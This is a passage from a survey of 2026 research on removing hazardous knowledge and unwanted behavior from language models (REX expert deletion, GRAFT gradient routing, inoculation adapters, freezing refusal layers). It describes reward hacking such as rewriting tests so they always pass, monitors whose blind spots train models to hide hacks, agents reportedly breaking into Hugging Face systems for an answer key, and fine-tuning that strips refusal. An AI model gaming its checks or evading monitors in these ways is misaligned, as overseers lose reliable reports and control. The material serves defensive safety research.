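The researchers then deleted the removable experts and their rows of the router. This deletion distinguishes REX from much ordinary unlearning. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *GRIP* that unlearning in a mixture-of-experts model often just trains the router to avoid the experts that hold the knowledge, and an attacker can force the model to use them again.

Any hazardous knowledge in the original experts and in the parts that stayed frozen remains after deletion. REX therefore finishes with RMU, the post-hoc method that scrambles a model's activations on forget data. Here RMU changes expert weights in only three early layers (layers 7 to 9 in Qwen3.5, for example).

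### Scores on three models

Jin and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with the multiple-choice questions from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which also introduced RMU. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25 percent. Because the questions cover material close to hazardous information but not hazardous itself, a low score is only indirect evidence that a model couldn't help with a weapon. According to *ICCU* (2026), the benchmark has 1,273 questions on biology and 1,987 on cybersecurity, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

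The table shows accuracy in percent, before any further fine-tuning. The column "With removable experts" gives the accuracy of the model after cleanup, with those experts put back.

| Experiment | Original model | With removable experts | Without them | MMLU, original | MMLU, without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 83.2 | 80.8 | 32.4 | 82.4 | 77.2 |
| Intern-S2, biology | 83.4 | 61.9 | 29.6 | 85.0 | 81.0 |
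| Gemma 4, biology | 78.9 | 71.0 | 33.6 | 74.3 | 68.7 |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 57.6 | 46.5 | 28.2 | 82.4 | 80.7 |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 58.9 | 52.8 | 26.3 | 85.0 | 84.1 |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 50.8 | 38.9 | 29.4 | 74.3 | 71.9 |

Deleting the removable experts lowered Qwen3.5's biology score from 80.8 to 32.4 percent. The paper's abstract compares this 48.4-point drop with a change of less than 3 points on MMLU, the general-knowledge test. The MMLU figure covers only the deletion, which lowered the score from 80.1 to 77.2 percent. The original model scored 82.4 percent, so the earlier steps had already lowered the score by 2.3 points, and the total drop was 5.2 points.

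More than half of that loss was in subjects close to the target. Qwen3.5's score fell from 86.9 to 66.9 percent on MMLU's ten biology and health subjects, but only from 81.7 to 79.0 percent on all the other subjects together. A developer who wanted a model with medical knowledge but no knowledge of virology would therefore have lost a good deal of the medical knowledge too.

The results for Intern-S2 and Qwen3.5 are not fully independent. InternLM's *Intern S2 Preview* describes a 35-billion-parameter model that its developers made by training Qwen3.5 further. Each result also comes from a single run.

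### Comparison with nine unlearning methods

Jin and colleagues applied nine post-hoc unlearning methods to the same models with the same data. Some methods ruined the model. For example, gradient ascent, which trains a model to predict hazardous text badly, cut at least one general score by more than half in all six experiments. The researchers left such cases out of the comparison.

Among the usable results, REX had the lowest score on hazardous questions in three experiments and came within 5 points of the lowest in the others. RMU was usually among the strongest alternatives. On Qwen3.5, RMU reduced the biology score to 44.1 percent, 11.7 points higher than with REX, but the model's MMLU score stayed at 82.4 percent. At this stage, the choice between them depends on how much general knowledge a developer would give up to remove hazardous knowledge more thoroughly.

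None of these comparisons includes a model trained without the hazardous texts. Shilov and colleagues and Roland and colleagues both used such a model as their standard. Without one, it is hard to know how close any of these scores is to that of a model that lacks the knowledge, but training a second Qwen3.5 on filtered data would take far more compute than REX.

### How much the deletion removes

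REX ends with RMU, so some of its effect might not depend on the removable experts. The researchers therefore tested each step alone. For the test without deletion, they applied the same RMU step to the original model.

| Biology score | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| Relocation and deletion, no cleanup | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| Cleanup only | 41.6 | 33.3 | 48.5 |
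| Relocation, deletion and cleanup | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |

The cleanup alone lowered the score much more than the deletion alone. Adding relocation and deletion to the cleanup lowered the score another 4 to 15 points. Jin and colleagues call the cleanup light, but it accounts for most of the drop in score before fine-tuning.

This also affects how to interpret the 48.4-point drop on Qwen3.5. Putting the removable experts back, with no other change, raised the biology score from 32.4 to 80.8 percent, and the researchers conclude that the knowledge is stored in those experts. Some of it surely is, but the rest of the model scored 62.9 percent without them before the cleanup, and the cleanup changed only three of the 40 layers. The other layers probably still contained much of their biology knowledge. The removable experts may have made that knowledge usable again by giving biology text a way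 around the scrambled experts.

Another control tested whether deleting other experts would have the same effect. In the biology experiment on Intern-S2, the researchers kept the removable experts and deleted eight randomly chosen original experts in each layer. Over five random selections, the biology score averaged 78.9 percent, almost unchanged from 79.4, whereas deleting the removable experts lowered it to 64.3. MMLU scores were about the same in both cases, at 82.4 and 82.3 percent.

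So the number of deleted experts doesn't explain the drop. But eight random experts out of 256 handle only a small share of biology text, while the removable ones handle most of it. Deleting original experts that handle a similar share would have been a harder test. The control also covers just one of the six experiments, and it applies to the 15-point drop from deletion before cleanup, not the larger drops in the main results.

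The researchers also repeated that experiment without parts of the training to see which rules mattered. With only the rule that each kind of text trains its own experts, the biology score after deletion was 68.4 percent, down from the original 83.4 percent. Switching off the removable experts on general text and adding the two router losses gave a modest further drop, to 64.3 percent. Switching off the experts without adding the losses gave 70.2 percent, slightly worse than doing neither. The full method also scored about a point lower on MMLU than the simplest version.

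### Fine-tuning the full model

Jin and colleagues then tested whether the removal would last through instruction training. For REX, they put the removable experts back into the cleaned model, trained all its weights on 250 million tokens of instruction data with the life-science material taken out, and then deleted those experts again. They also fine-tuned the models from the nine unlearning methods on the same data, in the same order.

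On Qwen3.5, the biology score rose from 32.4 to 42.8 percent with REX and from 44.1 to 78.3 percent with RMU. The original model scored 84.0 percent after the same training. REX had the lowest score in all six experiments, although on Gemma 4 in cybersecurity it was only 1.5 points below the next lowest.

The researchers summarize how well a removal lasts with the kept share:

$$\text{kept share} = \frac{W_{\text{original}} - W_{\text{after}}}{W_{\text{original}} - W_{\text{before}}}$$

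where $W$ is the score on hazardous questions for the original model, and for the altered model before and after fine-tuning. For biology on Intern-S2, REX gives

$$\frac{83.4 - 55.0}{83.4 - 29.6} = \frac{28.4}{53.8} \approx 0.53$$

REX kept about 53 percent of the removal, its worst result, compared with 80 percent on Qwen3.5 and 83 percent on Gemma 4. RMU kept only 3 percent on Intern-S2, where its score rose from 37.4 to 82.0.

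The kept share can be misleading for a method that removes little. Negative preference optimization, for example, lowered Intern-S2's biology score only from 83.4 to 76.9 percent. Fine-tuning then raised it to 77.6 percent, so the kept share was 89 percent. Jin and colleagues therefore compare REX only with the two methods that removed the most in each experiment.

The researchers attribute REX's result to the routing. When the fine-tuning data touch on the hazardous subject, the router sends those tokens to the removable experts, which do most of the learning, so deleting the experts later also deletes what they learned. There was probably little such text, since the data contained no life-science material. Something like absorption may also help. While the removable experts are present, the model already predicts related text fairly well, so training would do less to repair what the cleanup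 scrambled in the other weights.

After fine-tuning, the full model, with its removable experts in place, scored only 2.3 to 6.0 points lower on hazardous questions than an original model given the same training. A company could therefore offer the full model to vetted researchers.

### Fine-tuning after the deletion

The comparison with the nine methods is uneven in one respect, because the REX model still had its removable experts during fine-tuning, while the other models had to recover from unlearning without any help. Someone who downloads the REX model after those experts are removed can only train what is left.

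Jin and colleagues tested this order in an ablation. They fine-tuned the excised and cleaned model alone, with the same data and number of tokens. The last column of the table gives the lowest score any usable method among the nine reached after fine-tuning.

| Experiment | REX before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned, then excised | Excised, then fine-tuned | Best of the nine methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
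| Qwen3.5, biology | 32.4 | 42.8 | 63.0 | 76.0 |
| Intern-S2, biology | 29.6 | 55.0 | 64.6 | 75.6 |
| Gemma 4, biology | 33.6 | 41.3 | 55.7 | 60.8 |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 28.2 | 27.3 | 35.9 | 40.6 |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 26.3 | 29.8 | 35.9 | 40.1 |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 29.4 | 34.0 | 35.7 | 35.5 |

When the researchers fine-tuned the excised model alone, Qwen3.5's biology score rose from 32.4 to 63.0 percent. The kept share on biology was 40 percent for Qwen3.5, 35 percent for Intern-S2 and 51 percent for Gemma 4. REX's lead over the best of the nine methods shrank from 20–33 points to 5–13 points. In cybersecurity, REX led by less than 5 points on two models and had no lead on Gemma 4.

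After fine-tuning, the biology scores returned almost exactly to their levels between deletion and cleanup (63.0 against 62.9 percent for Qwen3.5, and 64.6 against 64.3 percent for Intern-S2). The simplest explanation is that fine-tuning undid the cleanup but not the deletion. The fine-tuning data had no life-science material, so the models are very unlikely to have learned the answers from it. Most of the knowledge that came back must have been in the remaining weights all along.

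The match does not hold on Gemma 4 or in any of the three cybersecurity experiments. In those cases, the scores ended well below their level before cleanup, so part of the cleanup's effect remained.

Relocation and deletion still made a lasting difference. After fine-tuning, original models that had been through only the cleanup scored about 16 points higher on biology than the excised models. This gap is better evidence for REX than the low scores before fine-tuning, because both sets of models had the same cleanup, the same data and the same order of steps.

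Shanghai AI Laboratory, which developed REX, found the same pattern in a fourth model. *Safin-1.5* (2026) describes a 35-billion-parameter model in which a single set of 16 removable experts per layer covered both biology and cybersecurity. On biology, 90 percent of the removal survived when the researchers fine-tuned the full model and then deleted the experts. Only 40 percent survived when they deleted the experts first and then fine-tuned the model, and 3.4 percent survived with RMU without REX.

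### Publishing the weights

According to the abstract of the REX paper, REX is the only method tested whose removal of knowledge survives later fine-tuning. This holds for a developer who still has the removable experts and can put them back for every update. The developer of Safin-1.5 put them back for a further round of safety training, after which the excised model scored 43.7 percent on biology and 33.2 percent on cybersecurity. A company that serves a model only from its own computers could keep doing this for each update.

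For published weights, the relevant scores are the 56 to 65 percent on biology from the model that was fine-tuned alone. People routinely fine-tune open models for ordinary purposes, and they could unintentionally restore much of the hazardous knowledge. These scores may understate the problem, because Jin and colleagues report no test of fine-tuning an excised model on hazardous text, as an attacker would.

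The REX experiments tested fine-tuning on the excised base model, but a company would more likely publish a version that had already gone through instruction training, so that is what a downloader would fine-tune. The published experiments don't settle whether more fine-tuning would restore less of the removed knowledge in that version, since it has already learned to follow instructions, or would continue to undo the removal.

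The question matters in practice because some developers of open models are starting to limit what they publish. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek has adopted a framework that includes restrictions on opening the weights of future models. A developer who hoped to meet such conditions with REX would have to fine-tune the excised model on its own, using both hazardous and harmless texts, and measure how much hazardous knowledge returned.

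REX also requires a mixture-of-experts model and a collection of texts that represent what the developer wants to remove. Such collections exist for biology and cybersecurity. They are harder to assemble for a bad habit that a model learns by trial and error, such as cheating on the tasks it is scored on.

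## GRAFT isolates reward hacking during reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a task, a program gives each attempt a score called the reward, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Reward hacking happens when a model earns a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing what the developer intended. For example, a model asked to write working code might rewrite the tests that check the code. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) mentions reward hacking as a possible explanation for an incident in which agents running an internal OpenAI model broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face to get the answer key to a cybersecurity test.

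A developer can label virology texts before training begins, but reward hacks emerge during training, so the developer has to recognize them as they appear.

### Penalties can favor the hacks a monitor misses

One way to discourage reward hacking is to check every attempt with a monitor, such as a second language model or a simple search for suspicious words, and lower the reward whenever it flags a hack. This works badly if the monitor always misses the same kind of hack. Suppose honest attempts earn an average reward of 0.5 and two hacks each earn 1. The monitor always catches the first hack and never the second. With a penalty of 2, the first hack earns −1 and the second still earns 1, so training favors the second. The developer then sees no flagged hacks and may conclude that the model has stopped cheating.

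Random mistakes by the monitor do less harm. If it caught each kind of hack 90 percent of the time, any hack would get an average reward of 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, and honest work would get a higher reward. Wong and colleagues similarly found that, in a coding task, penalties from realistic monitors mostly failed to prevent hacking, while simulated monitors with random errors did better even when they were no more accurate.

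### Two goals on a small grid

Cloud and colleagues used incomplete labels differently in their 2024 paper. They trained an agent to move around a 5-by-5 grid with two goal squares, Diamond and Ghost, and wanted it to go to Diamond and not to Ghost. The label available during training identified which goal the agent had reached only if that square was under oversight, which happened at random with a fixed probability. Otherwise, the label recorded only that the agent had reached one of the two.

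The agent could see which squares were under oversight, just as a language model might detect when its work is not being checked. No reward could fully express what the researchers wanted, because the program could not tell the goals apart without oversight. As a baseline, they gave a reward of −1 for reaching Ghost under oversight and +1 for reaching a goal otherwise. The resulting agent avoided Ghost under oversight but went to Ghost when it was not under oversight and was closer than Diamond.

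For gradient routing, the researchers used a network with two experts and a gate that mixed their outputs. Reaching either goal earned a reward of 1. When the agent reached a goal under oversight, the episode updated only that goal's expert and trained the gate to select it. Episodes without oversight trained the whole network as usual. After training, the researchers set the gate to use only the Diamond expert.

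With 1 percent oversight, this agent showed some useful behavior. At 5 percent, it performed about as well as the baselines did with six times as much oversight. One baseline trained only on episodes in which the program knew the outcome. With less than 40 percent oversight, that baseline never learned to take the shortest path to Diamond reliably, however long it trained.

However, the Diamond expert had not learned to avoid Ghost. It would walk onto Ghost, ending the episode, if Ghost lay on the shortest path to Diamond. The method also needed both the gate and the routing to work reliably, and the network had only 273,000 parameters.

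### Using scarce labels to decide where to learn

A later research plan from the same group argues more broadly for this approach by comparing the developer to a teacher who can catch only some cheating. If the teacher punishes every cheater caught in the midterms, students learn which methods go unnoticed. The teacher could instead study those cases quietly and use them to make the final exam harder to cheat on.

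In the same way, a developer can use a monitor's flags to decide which parameters learn. Because the reward doesn't change, training adds no incentive for the model to hide its hacks. This could help most where supervision is scarce, for example if AI systems do work that people cannot check quickly. A few reliable labels might be enough if training with them also localizes similar behavior that nobody labeled.

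An acknowledged drawback of the plan is that it shapes behavior less directly than a penalty does. The plan also includes a proposed test, in which developers let a model learn to reward hack, confine the hacking to one part of the network, and delete that part.

### One adapter to keep and one to delete

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, carried out a test of this kind with a method called GRAFT, short for gradient routing adapter fine-tuning. GRAFT starts with a trained model and freezes its weights. It then adds two adapters to every MLP layer, a retain adapter for wanted behavior and a forget adapter for hacking. The layer's output becomes

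$$\text{MLP}(x) + g_R(x) + g_F(x)$$

where $x$ is the layer's input, $g_R$ is the retain adapter and $g_F$ is the forget adapter. In a model with 8 billion parameters, each adapter had 64 neurons per layer, and together they added about 0.7 percent to the model's size.

| Attempt | Adapters that act | Adapters that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | Both | Both |
| Flagged as a hack | Both | Forget adapter, with its gradient doubled |
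| Anchor task | Retain adapter | Retain adapter |

Anchor tasks are similar tasks that the model ideally cannot hack. They train the model without the forget adapter, which the developer deletes before releasing the model to users.

GRAFT doubles the gradient on flagged attempts because they train only one of the two adapters. Without the doubling, the model would learn flagged hacks more slowly than unflagged ones, so the monitor would act as a weak penalty. Adam, a common optimizer, would undo much of the doubling because it divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, so Ward and colleagues had Adam estimate that size from what the gradient would be without routing.

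They also changed how training compares attempts. Their reinforcement learning method, GRPO, has the model make a group of attempts at the same task and compares each reward with the group's average. The result, called the advantage, determines whether an attempt becomes more or less likely. GRAFT calculates it as

$$\hat a = \frac{r - \text{average reward of the unflagged attempts}}{\text{standard deviation of all rewards in the group}}$$

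where $r$ is the attempt's reward. Suppose a group contains a flagged hack and an honest solution, each with a reward of 1, and two failures with a reward of 0. The average over all four is 0.5, so before division the three unflagged attempts would have advantages of 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. Their sum is negative, and the researchers found that such a bias made training less stable for the model without its forget adapter. Leaving the hack out of the average gives 0.67, −0.33 and −0.33, which add up to zero.

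Ward and colleagues chose small MLPs over LoRA adapters because LoRA separated the behaviors less well. Two LoRA adapters change the same weight matrix, so an unflagged attempt pushes both in similar directions. Small MLPs have their own hidden neurons and can develop differently.

### An arithmetic game with editable tests

The largest reinforcement learning experiment used Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and a number game. For example, the model might have to combine 44, 19 and 35 to make 98, using each number once. It returned two pieces of code, one with its answer and one with the test for that answer. It earned the full reward if its answer passed its own version of the test.

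The model could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, by removing the rule that each number must appear once, or by changing the problem to an easier one. The monitor caught every always-passing test and none of the other hacks. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on examples that made it hack occasionally, on 4.7 percent of attempts.

With no intervention, the model learned to use tests that always pass on most attempts. In two of three runs, it became far worse than the starting model at solving the game honestly. A penalty eliminated the always-passing tests, but on about 26 percent of attempts the model then removed the rule that each number must be used once. Penalties of different sizes gave similar results.

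With GRAFT, the full model used always-passing tests on up to 38 percent of attempts. Deleting the forget adapter reduced hacking of all kinds to an average of 1.6 percent over eight runs. Ward and colleagues report that the model also scored about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model on a version of the game that it could not hack, although the averages they list, 79.2 and 60.2 percent, differ by 19 points.

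Routing was responsible for the low rate of hacking. Without it, every attempt trained both adapters, and the model still hacked on about 22 percent of attempts after the researchers deleted one. The anchor tasks, which were ordinary programming problems, cannot explain the improvement at the game, because training on them alone raised performance only slightly.

The full model never learned the hacks that the monitor misses, probably because the always-passing tests already earned the full reward. Keeping those hacks from developing is useful, but this experiment doesn't show that deleting the forget adapter removes them.

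The comparison also depended on how often the model could hack. When it could hack on only half of the prompts, all methods did about equally well at the honest task. Inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that it may or should hack and then drops the instruction, now matched GRAFT on hacking too.

Some evidence suggested that the forget adapter had learned more than one way to hack. On a hackable set of LeetCode programming problems, the full model hacked on 39.6 percent of attempts, compared with 11.5 percent for the starting model. It mostly hacked by writing the visible test's expected answers into its code, which was impossible in the number game. Deleting the adapter reduced hacking to 9.9 percent.

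That broader effect was limited. In four of five other prompt formats that differed more from the training format, the full model hacked about as often as the starting model, and deleting the adapter lowered task performance by 3 to 7 points.

### Hacks the monitor never catches

Six small experiments with a 135-million-parameter model are a better test of whether GRAFT can remove undetected hacks. In one, the model answered simple questions about objects, such as what color a banana is. A correct answer earned 1 point. On questions about color, the model could earn another 0.1 points for using each of the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite". The monitor flagged the last three words but not "indeed".

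With a penalty, the model learned to use "indeed" consistently. GRAFT let the full model learn the whole range of hacks without pressure to prefer undetected ones. In some of the six environments, the full model used undetected hacks throughout training. After the deletion, GRAFT had the least hacking of all the methods tested, and the model was still better at the intended tasks than before training.

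GRAFT did use some penalties. Ward and colleagues found it hard to design separate anchor tasks for such a weak model, so they reused the same tasks with only the retain adapter active and penalized flagged hacks. These retain-only attempts made up 128 of every 640. The penalty therefore put some pressure on the retain adapter to hide its hacks, but much less than in ordinary training with a penalty.

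The researchers then made the monitor less reliable. It still missed all the hacks in its blind spot, and now flagged only 50, 25 or 10 percent of the others, chosen at random. GRAFT led to less hacking than the penalty at every level, and often reduced hacking considerably even at 10 percent. But it often did worse at the intended task.

These tests varied how many hacks the monitor missed, but not how often it flagged honest solutions. A flagged honest solution would train only the forget adapter, so the model could lose what it learned from that solution when the developer deleted the adapter.

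### Learning from recorded attempts

Ward and colleagues also tested GRAFT without reinforcement learning, by fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on recordings of other models doing programming tasks. Half of the recordings contained reward hacking, and the researchers labeled a random 20 percent of that half. Labeled recordings trained only the forget adapter, and most of the unlabeled ones trained both adapters. A random 1 percent of the unlabeled recordings served as anchors, although some of these anchors contained hacks.

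Each model then attempted 99 new tasks with flawed scoring. When a prompt told the models to look for loopholes, the GRAFT model did not hack on any task. The original model and a model trained only on honest recordings each hacked on about 30 percent. The GRAFT model solved about as many tasks honestly as the model trained on honest recordings. A model trained without routing hacked on about 80 percent of tasks.

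The result is striking because 44 percent of the unlabeled recordings contained hacks, and these hacks could train the retain adapter. A lack of exposure to other hacks therefore can't explain the result here. But the labels were missing at random, which is easier to handle than a monitor that consistently misses certain hacks, and each method had only one training run.

A model that ignores an explicit instruction to look for loopholes may also be less useful for legitimate tests of a scoring system. Without that instruction, models trained with most methods hacked the reward on fewer than 5 percent of tasks, and the version without routing solved more tasks than GRAFT did.

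### Why unflagged hacks may stay out of the retain adapter

Unflagged hacks train both adapters, so the retain adapter could learn them. Ward and colleagues suggest three reasons why it may learn little from them. The first, which applies only to reinforcement learning, is that a model that already earns a high reward from flagged hacks has less to gain from discovering others. This explanation fits the number game.

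The forget adapter may also make an unflagged hack more likely before the model has learned from it directly, so training would have less to change in either adapter. Finally, the forget adapter may absorb much of the update.

Evidence for absorption in GRAFT is weak. Unlike Shilov and colleagues, Ward and colleagues found no clear difference in gradient size between the two sets of parameters in exploratory tests with the small model. They don't report those tests in detail, so it remains uncertain how GRAFT suppresses unflagged hacks when the model does encounter them.

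### Where GRAFT fails

GRAFT cannot remove an unflagged hack if the forget adapter learns nothing relevant to it from the flagged hacks. In one small experiment, the model added three-digit numbers and earned extra reward for using the same four words as before. The monitor flagged answers that contained "indeed". When the researchers reversed the rule so that the monitor flagged only the hacks it had previously missed, the model still hacked about 60 percent of the time after the deletion.

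One possible reason is that the forget adapter had fewer flagged hacks to learn from. Judging by the starting model's behavior, the reversal cut the share of hacks the monitor could catch from about 81 to 19 percent. But that share was only about 20 percent in the experiment with household objects, where GRAFT worked. So a developer can't tell from the share alone whether removal will succeed.

The deletion can also remove useful skills. Honest, unflagged attempts train both adapters, so part of what the model learns about the intended task may end up in the forget adapter. Anchor tasks help prevent this. Without them, performance on the intended task fell close to zero in two of the six small environments and below the starting model's level in another. But in the number game, leaving them out made no significant difference.

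GRAFT also can't teach a skill that the model never tries to use. In a harder version of a sorting task, copying the list unchanged earned reward on only some prompts, but the model did it on all of them, so training had no honest attempts to reinforce. A penalty worked slightly better because it discouraged copying. Developers could combine the two approaches, using one monitor for penalties and another for routing.

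Training with GRAFT does not take much more compute than ordinary adapter training, although some of the small models needed extra steps before hacking disappeared from the retain adapter. It is less clear whether the results would hold with realistic monitors. Ward and colleagues used simple rules with known blind spots as monitors and chose tasks where penalties were certain to fail. They did not test language models as monitors during reinforcement learning, and the model being trained gave only one response per task.

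### Adapters that start out different

GRAFT needs a monitor throughout training. A blog post from around the same time, which Ward and colleagues cite as related work, describes an attempt to do without one. The experimenter wrote or generated about 20 pairs of solutions to programming problems, each with one honest and one hacked solution. The experimenter then averaged the difference between the model's activations on the honest and hacked solutions to get a steering vector, a direction that should represent hacking.

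When the model produced all the attempts itself, neither this vector nor any other steering vector classified them accurately enough to decide which to route. This vector had seemed to work very well in an earlier test, but the hacked solutions in that test came from a different source than the model's other attempts, so almost any meaningful direction could separate them. A vector that contrasted vampires with werewolves worked just as well.

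The experimenter then used the examples to set the starting weights of two LoRA adapters, pointing one toward hacking and the other away from it. Every attempt trained both adapters, with no monitor or routing. After 30 training steps, the full model hacked on 52.9 percent of attempts. Deleting the hacking adapter lowered this to 19.5 percent, and the model solved 17.2 percent of the problems honestly.

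It is unclear how much the choice of direction contributed. When the experimenter reversed the directions, the final model hacked on 22 percent of attempts and solved 15 percent, similar to the result with the original directions. Much of the drop might have come from deleting half of the newly trained parameters, whatever they had learned. The idea needs larger tests, but it would be useful if it worked because it requires only a handful of examples.

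### Adapters that already have the bad habit

In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) first train the unwanted behavior into an adapter. They then freeze this adapter, attach it to the model, and train a second adapter on data that contain both wanted and unwanted behavior. The first adapter already supplies the unwanted behavior, so training puts less pressure on the second to learn it. After training, they discard the first adapter and keep the second.

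For example, the researchers trained a model on French texts that gave dangerous advice about extreme sports. Training on such advice can make a model behave badly in many other situations. They wanted the model to learn to answer in French without learning the broader bad behavior. They trained the first adapter on conversations that covered unrelated subjects and had been rewritten to be harmful. The final model mostly kept the habit of answering in French and showed less of the bad behavior than one trained with inoculation prompting.

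In six experiments, an adapter trained on examples unrelated to the tasks worked about as well as one trained on closely matched examples. The adapter does have to contain the unwanted behavior. An adapter with random weights had almost no effect, and one trained on a different trait suppressed the behavior much less.

Across nine experiments, the basic method suppressed unwanted behavior more strongly than the alternatives but kept less of the wanted behavior. Two variants keep more of the wanted behavior by learning when to weaken the first adapter, but they suppress the unwanted behavior less and more often leave it open to being triggered by unexpected prompts. The margins of error were wide, so the size of the method's advantage is uncertain.

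Ward and colleagues describe GRAFT's forget adapter as a kind of inoculation adapter that continues to be updated during training. In their test with recorded attempts, GRAFT did better than a frozen adapter trained on the same labeled hacks. This suggests that updating the adapter during training helps, but each method was run only once. Riché and colleagues used only fixed training data, so their results do not show how well an inoculation adapter would work in reinforcement learning, where it would also influence which attempts the model makes.

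The methods require different knowledge of the bad behavior:

| Method | What the developer needs |
|---|---|
| GRAFT | A monitor that recognizes some hacks as they occur |
| Adapters set up from a steering vector | A few matched pairs of honest and hacked solutions |
| Inoculation adapter | Enough examples of the bad behavior to train an adapter |

To use GRAFT, someone has to know enough about the hacks to build a monitor, but no one has to collect hacks in advance. The other two methods depend on examples chosen beforehand and need no monitor during training. In the number game, a developer who knew only about always-passing tests could use any of the three. Whether that method also stopped the model from changing the rules would depend on how much the two hacks had in common inside the network.

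## Freezing and checking the weights behind safety behavior

To keep a model refusing dangerous requests, a developer has to protect weights instead of deleting them. Many models are fine-tuned after release, either by customers the company allows to do so or, if the model is open, by anyone. Fine-tuning can weaken refusal even when the training data is harmless. An obvious precaution is to find the weights that refusal depends on and freeze them.

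### Two findings from 2024

Two studies from 2024 tried freezing the weights behind safety behavior and reached different conclusions. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* compared how a model's internal vectors change from layer to layer for malicious and ordinary questions, and found that a few neighboring layers in the middle of the network are crucial for telling the two apart. It located the first and last of these layers by scaling the weights of candidate layers and observing how often the model then refused harmless questions.

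*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a later retest, gives the bands as layers 6 to 12 of 32 in a Llama 3 model, 6 to 14 of 32 in a Llama 2 model, and 6 to 11 of 18 in a Gemma model. Freezing the band during fine-tuning largely preserved refusal. It also maintained performance on the new task and took less computation than training every layer.

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for the individual weights behind safety behavior instead of layers. They estimated how much each weight in two Llama 2 chat models contributed to refusing harmful instructions and, separately, to following ordinary ones. About 3 percent of the weights mattered for refusing harmful instructions but not for following ordinary ones.

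They then froze weights in order of their importance to refusal, far more than that 3 percent, and fine-tuned the smaller model on 10, 50 or 100 examples. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the model answered without any of the usual refusal phrases.

| Weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 9.6% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
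| 28.8% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48.1% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.3% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing helped noticeably only with 10 examples. With 100, the model almost completely stopped refusing even when two thirds of its weights were frozen.

The two studies' disagreement is easier to trace to which weights they froze than to their data or models. One froze whole neighboring layers, while Wei and colleagues froze weights scattered through the network, which left some weights free to change everywhere. They suspect that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the old safety mechanism. The other study used ordinary examples, but Wei and colleagues also fine-tuned on ordinary instructions, from a public collection called Alpaca, in addition to testing an attack. Both studies included the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model.

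### A frozen weight in a network that changes

A network with two weights shows how a behavior can reverse while a weight behind it stays the same. Suppose the output is

$$y = w_2\, w_1\, x$$

where $x = 1$ stands for a harmful request and a positive $y$ means that the model refuses. Both weights start at 1, so $y = 1$. The developer freezes $w_1$, and someone then trains the network on data that call for $y = -1$. The loss is

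$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(y + 1)^2$$

With $w_1$ and $x$ both equal to 1, the gradient for $w_2$ is $w_2 + 1$. It stays positive until $w_2$ reaches −1, so training lowers $w_2$ from 1 to −1. The output is now −1, and the model complies. Throughout training, $w_1$ stayed at 1 and passed on the same signal.

If the developer froze $w_2$ instead, training could change $w_1$ to the same effect. The developer would have to freeze both weights to guarantee the output, but then the network couldn't learn anything. A large network has many more weights that could reverse a signal, so freezing a few of them gives a much weaker guarantee.

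### A retest on six models

Lee and colleagues fine-tuned six open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on small sets of harmful examples, and 100 examples were enough to nearly eliminate refusal. They then ran each original model alongside its fine-tuned copy and replaced the copy's internal state at one layer with the original's. Refusal returned abruptly when that layer was at or beyond a certain depth, which suggested that the layers up to that depth were the ones to protect.

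They froze all those layers and repeated the fine-tuning on the layers above. They used a separate model, Llama-Guard, to classify responses as safe or unsafe. The ranges in the table cover three runs.

| Model | Layers frozen | Refusal with the freeze | Unsafe responses without the freeze | Unsafe responses with the freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18 of 32 | 0–1% | 94–98% | 89–92% |
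| Tulu 3 8B | 16 of 32 | 0–3% | 89–94% | 53–74% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 17 of 32 | 0–2% | 84–94% | 49–72% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 21 of 40 | 0–1% | 89–95% | 23–63% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 32 of 48 | 0% | 92–98% | 65–84% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 40 of 48 | 0–1% | 87–96% | 70–86% |

The original models had refused 91 to 100 percent of these requests. After fine-tuning, the frozen layers were still bit-for-bit identical to the originals. In Llama 3.1, the layer at which refusal could be restored had moved from 15 to 27 or 28. The later layers had learned to turn an undamaged signal into compliance, much as $w_2$ did.

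Lee and colleagues also froze the bands of layers from the 2024 study, in the four models for which it reported them. This worked little better, and refusal still fell from above 92 percent to between 0 and 19 percent. Freezing the same number of layers elsewhere worked about as well. These findings limit the earlier result but don't overturn it, because the original tests used ordinary instructions or data with a hidden trigger, not examples of harmful answers.

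The freeze made unsafe responses less common in all six models, while freezing the same number of layers at the other end of the network produced almost none of this improvement. About 30 percent of the responses from the partly frozen models were safe but contained no refusal, compared with 7 percent without the freeze. Two thirds of these safe responses gave an explicit legal or ethical warning. A test that only counts refusals would miss them.

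Freezing also worked when there was little harmful data. Llama 3.1 kept refusing after 10 harmful examples but not after 25. When 5 percent of a larger training set was harmful, it still refused 74 to 92 percent of the time and learned the intended task. At 15 percent harmful, refusal fell to between 8 and 14 percent. A company that fine-tunes models for customers could use freezing to protect against a few harmful examples included by accident, but it would not stop a customer who chose how many to include.

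### Penalties on the weights that matter to safety

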